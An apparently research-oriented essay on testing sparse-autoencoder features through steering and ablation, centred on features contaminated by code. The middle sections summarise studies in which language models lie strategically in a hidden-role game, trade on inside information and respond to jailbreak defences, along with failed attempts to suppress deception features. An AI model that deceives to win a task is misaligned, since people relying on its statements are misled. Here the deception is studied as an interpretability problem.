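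Random control directions need to be the same length as the steering vector. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that study SAEs, gives a judging model three answers in shuffled order: one unsteered, one steered with the feature and one steered along a random direction of equal length. The judge rates from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer expresses the target concept. Adding a separate rating for code would adapt this test to contaminated features. Random directions usually do less damage than real features, so it also helps to steer with a few unrelated features from the same layer. If a feature for cooking also produces code at steering strength 4, the cause may be the model or the layer rather than the feature being tested.

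Code in steered output is hard to count with simple rules. Chatbots use `#` for headings and asterisks for bold text, so a search for symbols would mistake formatted prose for code. Checking whether a passage parses as a program would miss fragments of code. A classifier can do most of the counting, with the same spot checks as in the audit and a test on output from a feature known to produce code.

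Steering experiments also need code prompts, because a feature might produce the labelled concept in prose but do something else in a program. Code is normal in these outputs, so the test is whether the comments become more uncertain without the program changing in unrelated ways. An added comment such as "not sure this handles empty lists" would fit the label, but 40 lines of unrelated code would not.

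The last row of the table shows the same test with the suspected code part removed from the steering vector. Nearly all the uncertainty remains and most of the code disappears, as expected if the original direction combined uncertainty with code. But removing the code part also shortens the vector from 4 to 2.4, and weaker steering might produce less code anyway. Steering with the original direction at strength 2.4 would check this.

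When several features steer the model together, the equivalent test is to leave out the doubtful ones. Dropping one of five perpendicular directions of length one reduces the total length from $\sqrt{5}$ to 2, so the rest need to be about 12% stronger to restore it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that using more of the top-ranked features did not consistently improve steering and could eventually make it worse. An improvement after dropping a doubtful feature is therefore only weak evidence against it, since dropping any feature might have helped. Dropping each of the other four in turn would show whether removing the doubtful one helps more.

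## Ablation and suppression experiments: what removing features chosen by label or by behaviour shows

Researchers ablate or suppress a questionable feature to test whether the model needs it, which leaving the feature out of a steering vector cannot show. If the feature is contaminated, removing it can worsen performance in the other domain, so that a model meant to express less doubt also writes worse code. Removal can also produce a false negative. If the feature never produced the behaviour, the behaviour survives, and researchers wrongly conclude that the model does not rely on the concept.

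### Both errors in one example

Ablating the merged feature from the 3-4-5 example has these effects:

| Text | Vector (uncertainty, code) | Activation | Vector after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code comment admitting uncertainty | (3, 4) | 5 | (0, 0) |
| Code without uncertainty | (0, 4) | 3.2 | (−1.92, 1.44) |
| Prose admitting uncertainty | (3, 0) | 1.8 | (1.92, −1.44) |

Ablating the feature removes 64% of the code component from bare code, which could easily make the model's programs worse. It removes only 36% of the uncertainty from uncertain prose, so the model may go on expressing doubt. It removes all the uncertainty only from the code comment. Comments like that one fill the list of the feature's top activations, so someone who took test prompts from that list would see the ablation work perfectly.

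If removing a feature harmed the model's coding ability, published results would show a larger drop in programming scores than removing other features causes. A false negative appears as no change in the behaviour, but ablating a feature that was inactive on the test prompts also produces no change. Recording the feature's activation on those prompts first would rule out the second explanation.

The closest published result on whether removing code-related parts of a model harms another domain concerns weights, not SAE features. In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026), researchers removed a small region of weights that they had linked to coding. Scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell to zero in three base models, while removing other regions of similar size did far less damage. But scores on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, also fell in every condition,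 and the researchers call the region "code-biased rather than code-exclusive".

Side effects can also depend on the task. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed pairs of features, most recipes stayed readable, but none of the explanations of an engine did. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites earlier work in which SAE steering improved safety behaviour but worsened unrelated abilities.

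### Suppressing features chosen by label

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from lying by suppressing features they had picked by hand, mostly for their labels. They adapted a party game in which a hidden leader wins by getting elected. A prepared transcript casts the model as that leader in round six, when other players demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and an honest answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

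For the suppression tests, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE from Goodfire, and a version of the game about snails and slugs that avoids political associations. They tuned over 100 features between −1, which they describe as complete suppression, and +1, the maximum. Many had labels about deception, lying or scheming, but others were about identity or reporting. The model led the slugs but kept claiming to be a snail. It lied whether the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1.

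The researchers mention three exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie but made the text much less coherent. Amplifying the feature labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. Maximising a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies, an effect the grammatical label does not suggest.

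### Why the lying may have continued

The labels may be wrong, or at least wrong for this purpose. A feature labelled from novels and news reports about deception might detect deception as a topic and have no role when the model itself deceives. DeLeeuw and colleagues found some support for this in a Gemma model, where features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature about secrecy was reliably active. The Llama features may have behaved differently, since they come from a different model and a different SAE.

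Suppressing one feature may also fail to stop the lie because of redundancy, with other features or layers still carrying what the model needs for it. The result from suppressing three features together fits this explanation, but it also fits general damage, because a model that can barely write a sentence can't tell a convincing lie. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that lying may be so closely tied to playing the game that removing it breaks both, in which case some of the incoherent outputs would count as successful suppression of lying.

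Ablation can also understate a component's importance because of what happens in later layers. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge statements true or false. They worked with neurons and other directions in the weights, not SAE features. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Many later directions normally pushed against those neurons, and they pushed less when the researchers weakened the neurons' signal. Within the normal range, the contribution of a later direction $r$ was close to a straight line:

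$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal from the main neurons, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the direction's contribution without that signal, and a negative $\gamma_r$ means that the direction opposes the signal. Suppose a feature adds 3 to a verdict and a later direction with $\gamma_r = -1$ subtracts 1. Removing the feature also removes the subtraction, so the verdict falls by only 2 and the feature looks less important than it is. Of the 81 later directions that the neurons could reach, 52 opposed their signal in this way.

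The intervention may also have been too weak. DeLeeuw and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that suppressing a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, but avoiding a word is probably easier than abandoning a plan to win a game. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, provide better evidence that deception-related features can affect the output. They steered the same model with SAE features from the same company, including one with a nearly identical label about tactical deception, at strengths of no more than 0.6. On TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the model scored 0.44 when they suppressed several deception-related features together and 0.20 when they amplified them.

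These directions have some effect, even at lower strengths. But repeating a misconception is different from lying to win, and we can't tell from the difference between 0.44 and 0.20 whether suppression made the model more truthful or amplification made its answers worse.

*The Secret Agenda* does not show whether suppression failed because the labels were wrong, the features were redundant or the suppression was too weak. Telling these apart would require recording each feature's activation when the model lies, suppressing features singly and together, and trying several strengths. The researchers also do not report how many times they ran the game for each feature. If suppression reduced the rate of lying from 100% to 70%, a single run would still usually end in a lie. And they prompted the model to play "ruthlessly to win", so features for dishonesty in ordinary life may be irrelevant to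 what it does. The failure is evidence about labels in general but not evidence of contamination by code, because the researchers did not sort the features' activations by domain.

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues selected features by behaviour and still found some related to code. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information, then looked for the features whose average activation differed most between cases where it made the trade and cases where it refused. For a smaller Llama model's SAE, the four features they list include "Trade execution code patterns" and "Quantity fields in structured data". They take these features as a sign that the SAE captures ethical decisions. A simpler explanation is that text in which a model places an order looks different from text in which it refuses. They did not ablate the features, so either explanation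 could be correct.

### Twenty-six features chosen by contrast

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* describes a more careful test of features chosen without their labels. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how to do things such as fold a fitted sheet or calculate an average, while steering it towards an unrelated subject. In 7.4% of 4,877 responses, the model explicitly started again, with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right". This never happened in 7,892 trials without steering, some of which used other models.

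To find features that might be involved, the researchers collected one ordinary answer to each of 38 questions and then shuffled the answers so that none matched its question. They searched for features that distinguished the matched pairs from the shuffled ones and found 26. They set all 26 to zero during steering and, as a control, did the same with three sets of 26 random features that were active about as often and as strongly.

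| Condition | Responses | Repeated attempts | Successful corrections | Average score of first attempt, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% | 26.3 |
| The 26 features | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% | 27.4 |
| Random features | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% | 27.1 |

Repeated attempts fell by 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 2.9 if the responses are independent. They are not quite independent, since they answer only 38 questions, but the comparison with random features is strong evidence that the effect is specific to this set. First attempts were no worse, so the ablation did not simply damage the model's answers. The effect is modest, since about three-quarters of the repeated attempts remained.

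A check on 20 new questions gives weaker evidence. Repeated attempts fell from 23 of 239 responses to 14 of 238, which is in the expected direction but could be chance. The researchers report that successful corrections fell by 30–45%, but their figures for the full set of 26 show a fall from 5.0% to 3.8%, or about a quarter.

The labels of the 26 features are a good reason not to select features by label. Someone who did would probably have kept only the two about uncertainty or hesitation, which seem plausible for a model about to correct itself. Among the other labels, one is "Document structure and formatting tokens" and two mention "syntactical sugar", a programmer's term for convenient ways to write code, although none of the 38 questions is about programming.

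The researchers originally called the 26 features "off-topic detectors" but dropped the name after reviewers commented. They explain that automatic labels are often unreliable and that eight of the features were more active on matched answers than on mismatched ones. On the new questions, ablating only those eight reduced repeated attempts to 4.6%, compared with 5.4% when only the other 18 were ablated. If the set worked by detecting off-topic text, ablating the eight should have had no effect. The researchers therefore claim only that ablating the set reduces explicit self-correction.

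Another test supports their caution. When they gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it started over in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases. The visible text alone can therefore trigger a correction, and the 26 features might help the model write the words of a correction rather than detect that something is wrong. The experiment also did not measure programming ability, so any harm to code would have gone unnoticed.

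The jailbreak defence in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) also selects features by their behaviour, deliberately without using their descriptions, so bad labels cannot affect the selection. When the researchers later inspected 25 of the selected features, they still found it difficult to explain the model's behaviour from them.

### Code labels on features that respond to Markdown

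Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, also used contrast to select features, several of which had misleading code labels. They studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. These models tend to give higher scores to answers formatted in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text, even when an unformatted answer is better.

The researchers generated 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one with Markdown and one without, divided equally among chat, reasoning, maths and code. For each feature $j$ they calculated how much more active it was on the Markdown version and how much that difference varied, then ranked features by

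$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\bar\mu_j}{\bar\sigma_j + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar\mu_j$ is the average difference and $\bar\sigma_j$ its variability, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature that responded to Markdown only in answers about code would rank lower because its difference would vary a lot between pairs. The ranking therefore favours features that respond to formatting in every domain, a sensible precaution against confusing format with code.

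The paper compares some of these features' public labels with the text that activates them:

| Llama Scope feature | Label, shortened | What activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, 49738 | Software installation and usage instructions | Markdown headings and code blocks |
| Layer 3, 41935 | Data structures and functions in programming | Markdown markers for bold and italics |
| Layer 3, 20985 | Programming or code syntax elements | Asterisks and hyphens in code comments |

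These results concern code directly, but the error is the reverse of labelling a feature "uncertainty" when it responds to semicolons. Here the labels mention programming, while at least the first two features respond to formatting that also appears in other text. Software documentation is full of Markdown and supplies many of the top activations, which explains the labels. One of the quoted examples for feature 41935 is an emphasised phrase about being "mobile", which has no obvious connection to programming. Ablating this feature to remove knowledge of data structures would probably remove some sensitivity to bold text instead.

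Sun and colleagues ablated the ten highest-ranked features in six reward models and tested the models on RM-Bench, where a model picks the better of two answers. The wrong answer is better formatted in "hard" comparisons, the right answer is better formatted in "easy" ones, and both have the same formatting in "normal" ones. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points on hard comparisons. It fell by 5.1 points on easy ones, where formatting had been a useful hint, and by 1.0 on normal ones.

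Accuracy on code questions rose by an average of 1.3 points, although it fell by 1.8 in one model. This is only weak evidence that the ablation doesn't harm the models' ability to judge code. Before the ablation they scored 52% to 58% on code, where guessing gives 50%, so they had little ability to lose. The code figure also combines hard, normal and easy comparisons, so a gain on the hard ones could hide a loss on the others.

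Ablation did the clearest harm when Sun and colleagues took features selected for one reward model and removed them from the others, all from the same family of base models. In one of these, Tulu, accuracy rose by 28.4 points on hard comparisons but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy ones. Accuracy on normal comparisons fell by 10.4 points, which a smaller formatting bias can't explain because both answers have the same format. When the features were selected for Tulu itself, accuracy on normal comparisons fell by only 0.2 points. The labels and SAE directions are the same for every model, but the harm from removing a feature depends on how each model uses it.

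The researchers replaced each vector with the SAE's reconstruction, so their method also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Their main comparison lacks controls for reconstruction alone or for ten random features, either of which would show how much of the change comes from formatting features.

### An effect does not identify a meaning

Ablating the 26 features reduced self-correction, and ablating the Markdown features reduced a preference for formatting. These results show that the ablated directions affect the output, but not what they represent, because many descriptions fit the same effect. For example, a model might correct itself less because it no longer detects errors, because it is less likely to write "wait", or because it handles paragraph breaks differently.

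Sometimes an effect does not even show that the model normally uses the direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains this for activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a model's activity with the corresponding part from another input. A small network based on the paper's example has the same problem with ablation. For an input $x$, its three hidden units and output are

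$$h_1 = x, \quad h_2 = 0, \quad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output is normally $x$, and all of it comes from $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ has no connection to the output, and $h_2$ is connected but always zero. Ablating the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the units to $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, and the output becomes $-x + x = 0$. The ablation removes the output, even though neither unit normally contributes to it, because it gives $h_2$ a value it never normally has.

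The merged feature could mislead in the same way. Ablating it on uncertain prose leaves a code component of −1.44, which ordinary prose does not have. If this value made the model write more confidently, the researchers would conclude that the feature carries uncertainty. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* recommends repeating the intervention without the disconnected part of the direction and checking how much the remaining part normally varies. In the small network, ablating $h_2$ alone has no effect, which reveals the problem.

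Another useful check is to compare the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the whole component that contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which patching one direction reduced a measure of the model's preference by 46.7%, while patching the entire component changed it by only 8%. It also notes that other researchers still consider such effects meaningful. Their view is reasonable if the goal is to control the model, but it does not help show whether a label is correct.

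### A direct test for contamination by code

No published experiment appears to have ablated features with known contamination and measured the effect on both the concept and the code. Such a test could start with 60 features whose labels name something people express in prose, such as uncertainty, regret or politeness. The audit would supply 30 features with at least 30% contamination by code and 30 with less than 5%, with the two groups matched for how often and how strongly they activate on prose.

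The ablation should leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place, as it did in Hoang and colleagues' tests of features selected for particular tasks. Removing nine features selected for one task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. A large drop with near-normal controls is much easier to interpret than a small change with no controls.

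For an uncertainty feature, the experiment would have five conditions:

1. No intervention.
2. Ablation of the feature.
3. Ablation of random features with similar activity on both prose and code.
4. Ablation using only the part of the feature's direction that remains after removing its code component.
5. Removal of a direction calculated from the crossed passages, as the average difference between text with and without uncertainty.

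The fifth condition guards against a false negative caused by a weak intervention. If removing that direction does not reduce uncertainty either, the layer may be the wrong place to intervene, and the experiment provides little evidence about the feature. In the merged example, the fourth condition leaves the code component of bare code at 4 instead of cutting it to 1.44.

Each condition needs prompts whose answers should express uncertainty, such as questions about an unseen photograph, and ordinary programming problems with automatic tests. The two main measures compare the feature with the random controls:

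$$B = U_{\text{random}} - U_{\text{ablated}}, \qquad H = P_{\text{random}} - P_{\text{ablated}}$$

Here $U$ is the share of prose answers that admit uncertainty and $P$ is the share of programs that pass their tests. So $B$ is the feature's effect on the behaviour and $H$ is the harm to code. If the feature was active on both kinds of prompt and the fifth condition worked, the results would count as follows:

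| Effect on uncertainty ($B$) | Harm to code ($H$) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly positive | Near zero | The feature matters for the behaviour, and any contamination is harmless on these tasks |
| Clearly positive | Clearly positive | The feature matters for both, and contamination may be causing the harm |
| Near zero | Clearly positive | The feature matters for code, and its survival in prose says little about the concept |
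| Near zero | Near zero | The feature is redundant, or the model makes little use of it |

When ablation harms both the model's expression of uncertainty and its programs, the programs might be worse because good programming requires some representation of uncertainty. To check this, the researchers could measure how well the model predicts each token of existing code, separating passages where the programmer expresses doubt from the rest. Harm concentrated in the passages expressing doubt would suggest a shared concept, while harm concentrated in the rest, and absent in the fourth condition, would suggest contamination.

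When neither measure changes, ablating several features with similar labels together, with equally large random sets as controls, would help to detect redundancy.

The test would need about 290 programming problems per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 80% to 70%, or about 1,100 for a fall to 75%. Using the same problems in every condition would reduce these numbers.

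Comparing all 60 features would be most informative. If contamination matters to how the model works, $H$ should be larger for the 30 contaminated features than for the 30 clean ones, and should increase with the audit's estimate of contamination. If removing either group does equally little harm, then much of the code activity counted in the audit has no effect on the programs the model writes, and contamination is mainly a problem for people who use features to search or monitor text.
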